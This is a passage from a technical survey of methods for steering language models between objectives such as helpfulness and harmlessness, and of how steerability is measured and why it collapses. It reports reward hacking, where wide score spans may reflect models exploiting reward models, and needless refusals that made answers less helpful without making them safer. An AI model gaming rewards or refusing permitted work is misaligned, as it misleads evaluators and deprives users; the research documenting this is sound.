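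Panacea, which Zhong, Ma and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs even less storage. Like LoRA, it adds a low-rank update to the model's matrices. This update is a sum of simple components, each multiplied by a number called its singular value. According to Wang and colleagues, Panacea uses the objective weights as singular values, so raising a weight strengthens one component of the update. They consider it a special case of CLP, because adding components in proportion to the weights is a form of parameter averaging.

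*HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) takes an approach between putting the weights in the prompt and putting them in the parameters. It places eight trainable vectors in front of the embedded request, where the vectors for ordinary words would be. Two small networks take the objective weights as input and produce two matrices, whose product is a mask with one number for every entry of the eight vectors. Multiplying each entry by its number changes the input that precedes the request. The model thus receives the weights as continuous quantities and does not have to interpret the characters "0.8".

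Ren and colleagues train HyperDPO offline on existing preference data, with randomly drawn weights and a weighted sum of DPO losses. On a seven-billion-parameter model, they compared the area dominated by its Pareto front with that of DPO models trained separately at different weights. The areas were almost equal, at 0.16885 and 0.16873, but HyperDPO trained in about 2.4 hours, while the separate models took 26. HyperDPO also did better than averaging DPO specialists, which reached 0.14270. These areas are based on how well a model fits the preference labels for each objective, not on scores of the answers it writes, so they are weak evidence that a user would notice the effect of the weights.

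### The CLP experiments

The fullest comparison of prompts with parameters is in the CLP paper. Wang and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. Most of the policies were T5 models with 220 million parameters, which was small even in 2024. Two of the three rewards, an NLI reward and a reward for general quality, were of the same kinds as in the MO-ODPO experiments on TL;DR. The third, ROUGE, measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person and, like the quality reward, favours longer summaries. Wang and colleagues rescaled all three to a common range.

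CLP and the prompted baseline were each trained with REINFORCE for 30,000 steps, using objective weights sampled from a uniform distribution. Rewarded Soups also used 30,000 steps in total, divided between its specialists.

With two rewards, CLP and prompting both largely dominated Rewarded Soups. Training on intermediate weights therefore improved the summaries whether the model received the weights through CLP or through the prompt. Full CLP and attention CLP steered better, producing wide, even fronts, while the points for prompting and last-layer CLP bunched together. Wang and colleagues also tested 13 weightings of all three rewards. Rewarded Soups was best when a single reward had all the weight, as expected of a model specialised for that reward, and full CLP was consistently better at the other weightings.

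Prompting also needed about 60,000 training steps before the model could be steered, whereas full CLP and attention CLP could be steered after 10,000. Even after 90,000 steps, the prompted model was less steerable. Its front for NLI and quality shrank to a single point with 60 million parameters but spread out much better with 770 million, while CLP steered well at both sizes. Adding the weights to the prompt in full CLP helped slightly with one pair of rewards and made little difference with another.

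Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on TL;DR Reddit posts with a three-billion-parameter policy. Full CLP and attention CLP again steered smoothly and largely dominated the baselines, and last-layer CLP collapsed to a small region. Drawing more of the training weights from near the extremes tended to widen the fronts but sometimes reduced quality slightly. In a separate test on XSum, prompting was sensitive to how the weights were drawn, while CLP was not. This agrees with the experience of Gupta and colleagues, who had to search for a suitable weight distribution for MO-ODPO.

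The sample summaries show how this difference can appear in text. One article is about a radio presenter whom it calls only "Cash". His first name is Dave, but the article also mentions another presenter, Kenny Everett, and the models often produce the false name "Kenny Cash". Full CLP uses that name with a weight of 0.8 on ROUGE, but writes only "a radio DJ" with 0.8 on the NLI reward. The prompted model writes the same sentence at both settings, including the false name. Attention CLP also uses the false name at both settings, and its only change is to add "50 years ago" when ROUGE has the higher weight, although its fronts were nearly as wide as those of full CLP.

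Wang and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare summaries of 2,000 articles. When the NLI reward had a weight of 0.8, Gemini judged which summary was more concise. When the quality reward had that weight, it judged which was better and more comprehensive. Full CLP improved the win rate by 11.6 per cent over prompting and 4.9 per cent over Rewarded Soups, while attention CLP improved it by 16.5 and 9.5 per cent. Gupta and colleagues later used much the same test for MO-ODPO, and it has the same weakness as a measure of steering in both studies.

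The results support the claim that setting the weights through parameters is more reliable than setting them through prompts, at least for small models trained with REINFORCE. They are weaker evidence about prompts in general, because the prompted model improved with size and longer training. The algorithm may also be partly responsible, since the prompted model closely resembles P-MORL, which steered worse than MO-ODPO. Size alone is unlikely to solve the problem, though, since the prompted model of Karouzos and Aletras had nine billion parameters. A direct comparison of CLP with MO-ODPO would help, since the MO-ODPO experiments did not include CLP.

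### In the output probabilities

The third route leaves the specialists as they are and combines their predictions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call this multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step of writing, every specialist gives a probability for each possible next token. In the commonest form of the method, MOD raises these probabilities to the power of the objective weights and multiplies them:

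π_w(token) = π₁(token)^w₁ × π₂(token)^w₂ × … × π_m(token)^w_m / Z

where Z makes the results sum to one.

The formula follows from the exact solution for a policy with a KL penalty. Each ideal specialist is the reference model multiplied by exp(rᵢ/β). Raising each specialist to the power wᵢ, where the weights sum to one, and multiplying the results gives the reference model multiplied by exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_m r_m)/β). This is the ideal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards, and finding it takes no further training.

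Wang and colleagues use a toy problem with three outputs that fits the locked-car example. Full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a careful partial answer scores 0.75 on both. If the reference model gives all three the same probability and β is 0.25, the ideal policies are:

| Reply | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Mixed, w = 0.5 | Mixed, w = 0.8 |
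|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 72% | 1% | 21% | 52% |
| Refusal | 1% | 72% | 21% | 5% |
| Careful partial answer | 27% | 27% | 58% | 43% |

At equal weights, the partial answer becomes the most likely reply, although it is not the most likely under either specialist alone. This is because multiplying the specialists' probabilities favours a reply that has a moderate probability under both. A plain average would give the partial answer a probability of 27 per cent.

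This depends on both specialists still giving the partial answer a reasonable probability. Wang and colleagues consider the case with no KL penalty, in which each specialist always gives its own favourite reply. The partial answer then has zero probability under both, so no mixture of the two can produce it. In their test of this problem, Rewarded Soups also failed to find it, while CLP succeeded because it had trained at intermediate weights. A weak penalty causes nearly the same problem. With β = 0.01, the value that Gupta and colleagues used, each ideal specialist in the example would give the partial answer about once in 70 billion replies. The formula is still exact, but it relies on tiny probabilities that a real specialist has had almost no chance to learn. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, and the bound grows as the specialists' probabilities move apart.

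Shi and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Their analysis mostly assumes that a policy can store a separate probability for every case, so it ignores the errors of real networks. The theory also concerns whole responses, while the method works on one token at a time. Both specialists can give a token a high probability but then complete the sentence in incompatible ways.

The same arithmetic can change the strength of the KL penalty after training. Weighting a trained model and its reference equally has the effect of doubling β, and Ren and colleagues use this property in HyperDPO. CLP can do something similar by averaging in the reference model's parameters. Wang and colleagues found this approach competitive with an earlier method that mixes the two models' outputs, and about twice as fast because it runs one model per token instead of two.

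MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, removes the need for specialists. For each token, it runs one untrained model several times, each time with a prompt that describes a single objective, and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Because it keeps the objectives in separate prompts, it steered better than methods that combine them in one. It also adjusts the weights as it writes, in favour of whichever objective the answer has met least well so far. For example, if the user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and its running score is one point ahead of the other objective's, MATO lowers that weight to about 0.6 at the default setting. This protects the weaker objective, but it also means that the method may override the user's weights.

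### What each route costs to serve

Gupta and colleagues defend prompts on the ground that they are cheaper to serve. The costs of the main methods, for m objectives, are roughly as follows:

| Method | Parameters to store | Work for a new setting | Work for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-ODPO, Rewards-in-Context | One model | Change the prompt | Run one model |
| HyperDPO | Slightly more than one model | Compute a small mask | Run one model |
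| Attention CLP | About 1 + 0.2(m − 1) models | Average the attention layers | Run one model |
| Rewarded Soups, full CLP | m models | Average all parameters | Run one model |
| MOD | m models | None | Run m models |

Specialists that consist of low-rank adapters on a shared model would need much less storage than the table suggests.

Running several models is the most persistent of these overheads because it applies to every token. Luo and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per token for MOD, compared with 0.05 for Rewards-in-Context. Parameters need to be averaged only once per setting, so a company that uses one setting for all its customers can do this in advance.

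The case for prompts is stronger when every user has a different setting, provided that the weights in the prompt do change the model's output. Processing many requests together saves money, but the requests must share the same parameters. Requests with different weights in their prompts can share a batch. With full CLP, each setting needs its own averaged model, so the server must either keep many models in memory or process the requests separately. Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem in training, where they drew one set of weights for each batch of 32 examples because drawing one for each example would have been less efficient. They acknowledge that prompts need no extra parameters, but object that prompts take up part of the model's context and are sensitive to how the weights are written.

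### Methods that accept no weights after training

Some methods assign weights to objectives only during training, so the user of the finished model cannot adjust them. Dynamic reward weighting and MGDA-Decoupled both work this way, although their papers use much the same vocabulary of weights, trade-offs and Pareto fronts as papers on methods that let users set the weights.

Lu and colleagues describe two versions of dynamic reward weighting. In the first, the developer chooses the weights, and training multiplies the combined reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger after a step that extends the front. In the second, the weights change during training. An objective gains weight when its gradient, the direction in which it would change the model's parameters, is large or aligns with the gradients of the other objectives. On mathematics problems, all three objectives started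 with equal weights, but the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which took longer to learn. These weights reflect the progress of training rather than anyone's preferences.

MGDA-Decoupled, the method of Vári-Kakas and colleagues, computes its coefficients from the DPO losses. At each step it divides every objective's gradient by its current loss, finds the shortest weighted average of the results, and applies the same coefficients to the original gradients. This favours objectives that seem to be furthest from their optimum. If two of the divided gradients are at right angles and one is half as long as the other, the shorter one gets a coefficient of 0.8. Their experiments covered helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The algorithm has no setting that a developer could use to make the model more honest, even when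 retraining it.

Such methods suit an operator who wants one good balance for everybody but does not know which fixed weights would produce it. But their plots can mislead a reader looking for steerability. Lu and colleagues draw fronts made of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments in training. A wide front of this kind shows that the balance between accuracy and brevity shifted during training. A user would have to switch to a different copy of the model to move along it.

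## How steerability is measured

Researchers nearly always test steerability with a weight sweep, like the one Gupta and colleagues ran for MO-ODPO. The model answers one set of prompts at several settings of the objective weights, and its mean scores at each setting become a point on a plot. Karouzos and Aletras used 1,354 test prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, with one response per prompt at each of eleven settings. The prompts have to stay the same across settings. A question about bread is easier to answer harmlessly than one about explosives, so a different mix of prompts at each setting would move the points even if the objective weights had no effect on the model's responses.

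Karouzos and Aletras summarise each sweep with these measures:

- Hypervolume is the area of score space that the model's points dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. To find it, draw a rectangle from the reference point to each of the model's points and take the area that the rectangles cover together. With three or more objectives it is a volume.
- The non-dominated count is the number of distinct points that no other point in the same sweep dominates.
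- Span is the difference between the highest and lowest mean score on an objective as the weights vary.
- Reversals are the steps at which an objective's weight rises but its mean score falls.

### High hypervolume without steering

Hypervolume is probably the most widely reported of these, but it can be higher for a model that ignores its weights than for one that follows them. Take three imaginary models whose scores run from 0 to 1, with the reference point at (0, 0) and w as the weight on the first objective:

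| | Constant model | Steerable model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at w = 1 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.2, 1.0 |
| Scores at w = 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Scores at w = 0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.2 |
| Hypervolume | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Non-dominated count | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Span of each objective | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reversals for each objective | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The constant model has the largest hypervolume, although changing the objective weights has no effect on it. The reversed model does the opposite of what the user asks, but it produces the same three points as the steerable model, so the two have the same hypervolume, non-dominated count and span. Only the number of reversals distinguishes them. That number is not enough on its own to measure steerability, because the constant model has no reversals.

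Hypervolume is still a reasonable measure of quality. If, for every point of model A, some point of model B dominates it, then B always has the larger hypervolume. The constant model is also the better choice for a user who wants balance, since at equal weights it scores 0.8 overall and the steerable model scores 0.6. But hypervolume depends only on which points a model reaches, and testing steering also requires knowing which weights produced them.

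The reference point can change the ranking too. With the reference point at (−0.3, −0.3), the constant and steerable models tie at 1.21. At (−1, −1), the steerable model leads 3.52 to 3.24, because a more distant reference point gives extreme scores more weight. Rescaling the scores has similar effects, so hypervolumes from different papers are rarely comparable.

Trained agents show the same problem, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues found in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026). They trained agents to play versions of Tetris, Snake and a multiplayer battle game, each with three separate rewards. One kind of agent received the objective weights as an input. Another was an ordinary agent with no such input, so it could not respond to them. They evaluated the agents at 30 evenly spaced settings of the weights:

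| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary agent | Hypervolume, agent with weights | Rank correlations, agent with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | 1.33 | 0.37 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

The ordinary agent had the larger hypervolume in two of the three games. In the battle game, its hypervolume was close to 1.331 (1.1³), the maximum after rescaling, so it must have come close to the best recorded score on all three rewards at once. A player might well prefer that agent for its scores rather than for following instructions.

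Other common measures were little better. Sparsity is the average squared gap between neighbouring points, and researchers usually treat a low value as good because it means a finer choice of results. A model whose points all coincide has a sparsity of zero, which counts as perfect. In all three games, the agent with weights had the highest sparsity, which would usually be read as the worst result.

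Expected utility comes closer to what users want. It averages the overall score across many settings of the weights. One common version scores each setting by the best point in the whole sweep, even if the model produced that point under different weights. Over the three settings in the first table, this version gives both the steerable and reversed models 0.87. Scoring the point the model actually produced at each setting lowers the reversed model to 0.33 and leaves the constant one at 0.80. This second version is clearly better, but it still combines quality with steering, so a constant model that scored 0.9 on both objectives would beat the steerable one.

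### Measuring order

The rank correlations in the table of games directly measure whether scores follow the order of the weights. For each objective, de las Heras Molins and colleagues ranked the 30 settings by that objective's weight, ranked them again by the score the agent achieved on it, and computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brought a higher score, and −1 means that it always brought a lower one.

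Each objective needs its own steerability figure, because an average can hide both successes and failures. In Snake, the agent followed the weight on one reward almost perfectly, hardly responded to the weight on another, and moved in the opposite direction to the weight on the third, possibly because of how that reward was designed. The three correlations average 0.05, which would suggest that the weights had no effect on the agent.

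The correlations of −0.16 and 0.06 may be due to chance. If the weights had no effect and the scores varied at random, a rank correlation over 30 settings would have a standard deviation of about 0.19. With the eleven settings typically used for language models, the standard deviation is about 0.32, so even a correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence that the weights have an effect.

Earlier research on reinforcement learning often used the cosine of the angle between the weights and the scores, which is 1 when the scores are in the same proportion as the weights. A model can get a high cosine even if it doesn't respond to the weights. The constant model in the example averages 0.80, compared with 0.99 for the steerable one, and in Snake the ordinary agent and the agent with weights both scored 0.783. The cosine also doesn't show the direction of an error. If a user asks for equal weights, scores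 of (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) get the same cosine, although the first response leans too far towards helpfulness and the second towards harmlessness.

*One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure of order called rank accuracy, which is the share of all pairs of settings in which the higher weight brings the higher score. Random scores give about 0.5. Small fluctuations between neighbouring settings can dominate a count of reversals, but they have less effect on rank accuracy. Suppose a model's mean scores over eleven settings are 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 9, 8, 11 and 10. Five of the ten steps are reversals, as one would expect from pure noise, but 50 of the 55 pairs are in the right order, so rank accuracy is 0.91.

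Rank accuracy measures the order of scores, not the size of the differences between them. A model whose helpfulness rises by 0.001 at every step has perfect rank accuracy, even though no user would notice the difference.

### Slope and selectivity

For size, Huang and colleagues measure how steeply each score changes with each weight. They trained simulated humanoid robots to walk with five adjustable features of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. In the test they raised one feature's weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 evenly spaced settings while the other four shared the remainder equally. They repeated this for each feature and collected the results in a table that they call the Preference-Reward Responsiveness (PRR) matrix:

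PRR[j][k] = average of (change in score j ÷ change in weight k) over the steps of the sweep

Each diagonal entry, called Self-PRR, is a feature's response to its own weight. Cross-PRR is the mean absolute change in the other four features. Selectivity is the mean Self-PRR divided by the mean Cross-PRR, so a value above 1 means that, on average, a weight affects its own feature more than the others.

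In the earlier example, Self-PRR is 0 for the constant model, 0.8 for the steerable one and −0.8 for the reversed one, so it captures both the size and the direction of the response. With evenly spaced settings, however, the intermediate scores cancel out of the average, leaving the last score minus the first, divided by the change in weight. A model that moves gradually between two scores therefore gets the same Self-PRR as one that jumps between them at a single setting, and telling them apart requires plotting the full curve.

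Selectivity needs even more care, as two of the training methods show. One added up the rewards at the start of each update, while the other kept a separate training signal for each objective until later.

| Measure | Rewards combined early | Signals combined later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-PRR | 0.454 | 0.232 |
| Cross-PRR | 0.285 | 0.108 |
| Selectivity | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.847 | 0.811 |

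Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between range and precision. But the more selective method barely responded to two of the five weights. Its Self-PRR was 0.040 for energy use and 0.009 for smoothness, and its rank accuracy for smoothness was 0.53, close to chance. Because selectivity is a ratio, it can be high for a policy that offers little control, if the numerator is small and the denominator is even smaller.

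Cross-PRR also counts every change in another objective as interference. When the weights sum to one, raising one of them lowers the rest, so a user who asks for more arm swing is also asking for less attention to smoothness. This makes selectivity nearly useless when two objectives directly conflict. The steerable model in the example follows its weights well, but its selectivity is only 1 because each objective loses exactly what the other gains. The measure is more informative with three or more objectives, especially if the results show which objectives rose and which fell.

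Another problem with hypervolume is that a policy can score well on it without responding to its weights. For the same experiments, Huang and colleagues calculated that a policy unaffected by its weights, scoring about 0.5 on each of the five features, would have a hypervolume of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Their methods reached between 0.10 and 0.32, so they concluded that the policies did respond to the weights. That conclusion depends on the assumed score of 0.5. A constant policy that scored 0.64 on every feature would reach 0.11, and one that scored 0.79 would reach 0.31. The slopes and rank accuracies are much better evidence that these policies respond.

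Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison in another simulation system, where combining the rewards early gave the highest mean Self-PRR (0.510) but the lowest hypervolume (0.238). Combining them later gave a Self-PRR of 0.485 and a hypervolume of 0.298. A developer who chose by hypervolume would not have chosen the most responsive policy, although the differences in Self-PRR are small compared with the variation between training runs.

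### Comparing the texts directly

Slopes depend on numerical scores, which can be too coarse to register a change of emphasis in a text. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) found this problem with absolute scores in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, so they used comparisons instead. They asked a language model questions about climate and steered its answers towards one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. A separate judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered answer to the same question and picked the one that emphasised a given value more.

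The target effect is the share of comparisons in which the steered answer put more emphasis on the requested value, with ties counting as half. Spillover is the same share for the other three values. The net steering effect is the target effect minus the spillover. If steering only makes answers more opinionated in general, both shares rise together and the net effect stays near zero.

Pan and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector for the chosen value to its internal state, a technique called activation steering. The vectors for different values overlapped heavily, so adding one also moved the model towards the others. They corrected for this by adjusting how much of each vector to add so that the overlaps cancelled. This raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points on a three-billion-parameter model, over 200 questions and all four values.

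Most of that improvement came from lower spillover, which fell from 49.4 to 42.9 per cent, while the target effect rose only from 55.2 to 56.8. A spillover below 50 per cent means the steered answers usually put less emphasis on the other values than the unsteered ones did. The user may want this, but it differs from strengthening the requested value. For duties to future generations, the corrected method had a net effect of 2.7 points even though its target effect was 48.8 per cent, slightly below chance. The net effect should therefore be reported alongside the target effect and spillover.

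Spillover seems to matter more as the number of objectives grows. With eight or ten values, the uncorrected method had a negative net effect, meaning the unrequested values gained more than the requested one. The correction kept the net effect positive. In the four-value test, instructing the model to emphasise the requested value gave a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the corrected method's 14.0. However, the strength of such instructions varied by a factor of two depending on their wording.

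The main experiments requested only one value at a time, so they tested whether steering is specific, not whether it is gradual. The same method would work equally well for gradual changes. A judge could compare a model's answers to the same prompt at w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, without knowing which is which, and pick the more helpful one and the more harmless one. If the weights had no effect, each answer would win about half the time. Neither of the Gemini comparisons described earlier did this.

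### Does 0.3 mean 0.3?

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, distinguish directional steerability, or whether a model follows the requested preference, from calibrated steerability, or how far it follows it. They studied reward models, which judge answers rather than write them. Theirs read a set of example comparisons and then judge new pairs by the same standard.

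The researchers tested direction by reversing the labels on the examples, so that the harmful or dishonest response counted as the better one. With enough examples, the reward model chose the harmful or dishonest response in up to 89 per cent of new pairs. To test calibration, they reversed only a fraction r of the examples, for eleven values of r from 0 to 1, and measured how often the model chose that response. Ideally this rate would equal r. The average absolute difference between the rate and r, which they call the expected calibration error, was 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64.

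For comparison, a model that chose the reversed answer half the time, whatever the examples, would have an error of 0.27. In a separate test on a safety dataset, a standard reward model that learned from examples without the new training objective did hardly better, with an error of 0.26 with 32 examples. The full method reduced the error to 0.10. Hypervolume on the same dataset rose only from 0.35 to 0.40, so it showed much less of the difference in how the two models responded to the mixture.

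Calibration is harder to define for objective weights, because a weight of 0.3 does not mean that the output should have 30 per cent of some property. Without a KL penalty, the best policy in the locked-car example switches abruptly at w = 0.5, so a model that changed gradually with the weight would be wrong. A test of calibration needs a target for each setting, which specialist models trained at the same weights could provide.

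### Noise, averages and biased scores

Even a model whose answers don't depend on the weights will have a positive span if those answers vary at random. If each mean score has a standard error of 0.01, the highest of eleven such means will exceed the lowest by about 0.03 on average, and about five of the ten steps will be reversals. Using more prompts reduces the random span but not the expected number of reversals. Always choosing the most likely next token removes the randomness of sampling, but changing "0.3" to "0.4" in a prompt can still alter an early word, which then changes the rest of the answer in ways unrelated to the objectives.

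A shuffled-weight baseline estimates the spans to expect if the weights had no effect. The tester randomly reassigns each prompt's eleven responses to the eleven settings, recomputes the mean scores and the span, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the real span is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the weights probably matter. The test takes little computation because it reuses existing responses, and it also works for slopes and rank correlations.

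Shuffling does not show whether a model learned to respond to the weights by training on different ones, but a control model can help. Karouzos and Aletras trained one at equal weights only, then varied its weights in the test. Its mean helpfulness still had a span of 0.12, so a small span is poor evidence that training has taught a model to use its weights.

Results also vary between training runs, and testing a single model cannot reveal this variation. Huang and colleagues trained a model three times with each method. For one method, rank accuracy for arm swing averaged 0.75 across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a single run could look either excellent or close to chance.

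Averages over prompts can also mislead. The steerable model's mean of (0.6, 0.6) at equal weights could come from balanced answers or from an even mixture of answers at its two extremes. The means can also form a smooth curve if the answer to each prompt switches from one extreme to the other at a different weight.

Scores on individual prompts can move against the average. Karouzos and Aletras print one model's answers to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the harmlessness score falls from 10.6 to 5.8, then rises to 7.8. Yet across all prompts, the model's mean harmlessness never moved in the wrong direction as the weights changed. One prompt with one answer at each setting proves little, but researchers could easily report the share of prompts on which the score moved as requested.

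Reward hacking can also distort these measures, because a wide span may reflect different ways of exploiting the reward models. The risk is greatest when the same models are used for both training and scoring, as they were for some methods in the comparison by Luo and colleagues described earlier. In one task, Karouzos and Aletras had models rewrite comments to hide personal details, and used the same language model to check for leaks in both training and testing. They caution that the scores from this task do not establish that the rewritten comments protect anyone.

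An independent judge reduces this risk but makes its own errors and may, for example, favour longer answers. When Pan and colleagues repeated the judgements with a second model, the net steering effect of their corrected method was 15.25 points, compared with 15.42 under the original judge. The two judges agreed only moderately on individual comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Automatic judges are therefore more reliable for averages over hundreds of answers than for any single answer.

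### What a sound report would give

No single number covers quality, size, order and specificity, so a report on a steerable model should include several:

- a plot of the sweep with the weights marked on every point, and the hypervolume with its reference point and rescaling;
- for each objective separately, the span, the slope against its own weight and the rank accuracy, next to the values from shuffled weights;
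- with three or more objectives, the signed change in every other objective as each weight rises;
- the share of prompts on which the scores move as requested, and how many different kinds of answer a typical prompt receives across the sweep;
- verdicts from a judge that played no part in training, comparing the model's own answers at different weights;
- results from at least three training runs;
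- a check that the answers remain usable at every setting, as Huang and colleagues did by recording how often their robots fell over.

An ordinary sweep's responses and scores can supply nearly all of this, apart from the judge's verdicts and the extra training runs. If the weights have little effect, the plots for individual prompts are the best place to start looking for the reason.

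## How steering collapses, and why

A conditioned policy collapses when it produces one kind of response, or only the two extremes, across the range of weights. A policy can also fail when raising an objective's weight lowers the score on that objective. These failures look different on a plot and probably need different remedies.

Given the request about the locked car, a policy with only one style might name the tools and omit the steps, whether the weight on helpfulness is 0.1 or 0.9. Gupta and colleagues call this mode collapse, and the points bunch together on a plot. A policy with only the two extremes either gives full instructions or refuses. They call this bimodal collapse, because the policy cannot balance the two objectives.

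Bimodal collapse can be hard to see in mean scores, because they still change smoothly if the weight shifts the proportions of the two extreme answers. Suppose full instructions score 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, a refusal scores 0.2 and 1.0, and a careful partial answer scores 0.8 on both. An even mixture of instructions and refusals averages only 0.6 on both. If the front is a straight line between the two extremes, it is therefore worth reading some of the answers to check for collapse.

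Movement in the wrong direction is harder to establish, because noise alone reverses about half the steps. The prompt-conditioned baseline of Karouzos and Aletras had the fewest reversals of the four conditioned baselines on that model, with three in helpfulness and two in harmlessness. Most of these reversals probably result from weak steering.

The needless refusals that Lee and colleagues found on Anthropic's data are a clearer case. When reward models not used in training scored the answers, putting more weight on harmlessness made the answers both less harmless and less helpful across the harmlessness-heavy half of every front. Every method had this problem, so the fault lay in the reward model used for training, not in how the policies received their weights.

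### What happened when α changed

Gupta and colleagues studied collapse by training MO-ODPO with several values of α, from low ones that draw mostly extreme weights to high ones that draw mostly balanced weights. The two benchmarks responded in opposite ways:

| Benchmark | Low α | High α | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Only helpful or harmless extremes | More steerable | 1.0 |
| TL;DR | More steerable | Responses gather around one point | 0.7 |

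The distribution of weights plausibly explains the result on Anthropic-HH. At α = 0.3, the lowest value tested, about 46 per cent of the weights round to 0.0 or 1.0 and only 23 per cent fall between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 61 per cent at α = 1.5, the highest. At α = 0.3, the policy is therefore seldom trained on balanced weights, and it can match most of the labels just from which of the two weights is larger.

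By the same reasoning, a low α should have caused bimodal collapse on TL;DR, but it did not. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference. Each setting was run only once, so chance may explain part of it, although a trend across five values of α is harder to dismiss as chance than a difference between two runs. It is odd that the best α on Anthropic-HH was 1.0, given that a higher α made the policy more steerable. Presumably the choice also depended on response quality.

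### How common is collapse?

Collapse also occurs in methods that don't put the weights in the prompt. Wang and colleagues saw it in one version of CLP, which uses the weights to set the model's parameters, and in their smallest prompted model. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved the mean scores of Karouzos and Aletras's prompted model by less than 0.4, yet this was the most responsive of their four conditioned baselines. The others were the parameter-based Panacea, the prompt-based method from *One Model for All*, and PRISM, which combines the predictions of several jointly trained branches.

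The same four baselines did worse at rewriting comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording. Their widest spans were 0.004 for wording and 0.018 for hiding details, so going through all eleven settings changed the verdict on roughly two comments in a hundred. How responsive a method looks can depend on the model and task, however. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the method from *One Model for All* had spans of 0.577 for helpfulness and 0.296 for harmlessness, the latter close to the 0.319 of Karouzos and Aletras's own method.

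Methods that merge specialists can collapse too. Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups, trains each specialist on a mixture of objectives, with most of the weight on one. Lee and colleagues found that its front collapsed when the larger weight was 0.6, the value its developers recommend. This is not very surprising, since a specialist trained with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 may differ little from one trained with 0.4 and 0.6. Lee and colleagues also left out the method's extrapolation step, which might have widened the front.

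However, Rewards-in-Context steered well in experiments by Luo and colleagues. MO-ODPO (at its best values of α) and MAESTRO also steered well in experiments by their own developers.

Most reports of collapse come from people comparing their own method with someone else's. Karouzos and Aletras adapted the baselines to their own training set-up, and Lee and colleagues had to reimplement MO-ODPO and Panacea. Neither is improper, but a baseline in an unfamiliar set-up may do worse than it could. The report from Gupta and colleagues is the most credible because the method that collapsed was their own. Collapse may also be under-reported, because developers have little reason to publish a method of their own that collapsed.

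Researchers have no agreed threshold for "collapse", and they also use the word for other things. Lee and colleagues write that Rewards-in-Context "collapses" under reward models from outside its training, but the main problem there was low scores. The studies show that several kinds of method can collapse, on both old and current models, but they give no basis for estimating how often this happens.

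### Labels that do not depend on the weights

At least four causes could produce these failures. Simple calculations with invented scores show how each would work, but measurements support some causes better than others.

The most direct cause would be a shortage of weight-sensitive pairs. Suppose a share q of the pairs is weight-sensitive, and the weights at which their order changes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Moving the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 then reverses the label on 0.4q of all pairs. That is 30 labels in a hundred if q is 75 per cent, but only four if q is 10 per cent, and errors in the reward models could easily hide the effect of so few.

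The share depends on how the two rewards are related. If the score differences follow a joint normal distribution, it works out as follows:

| Correlation between the two differences | Weight-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.65 | 73% |

The last row is close to the 74 per cent that Lee and colleagues measured on their two dialogue datasets, where the rank correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness was about −0.65. Their reimplementation of MO-ODPO therefore probably did not collapse for want of such pairs, at least at the start of training. (Where two objectives hardly conflict, the shortage is real, but then a small response to the weights may be correct.)

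A shortage of weight-sensitive pairs could still develop later, because both responses in a pair come from the current policy. Once the policy has settled into one style, the two responses resemble each other, their scores are close, and small errors in the reward models decide the label. If the policy instead writes only the two extremes, instructions and refusals, these tie at 0.6 under equal weights, and no label can favour the careful partial answer because the policy never writes one. Either form of collapse might therefore sustain itself. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report how the share of weight-sensitive pairs changes during training, although their methods already produce the scores needed to count them.

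### Unequal reward scales

A model learns little from weight-sensitive pairs if their order always changes near one end of the weight range. In the earlier example, multiplying the helpfulness scores by ten moved the weight at which responses A and B change order from 0.57 to about 0.12.

If training draws the weights uniformly and rounds them to one decimal place, the share of labels that favour A rises from 45 to 85 per cent. A policy trained on such pairs would appear to have a single style, except at the far end of the range.

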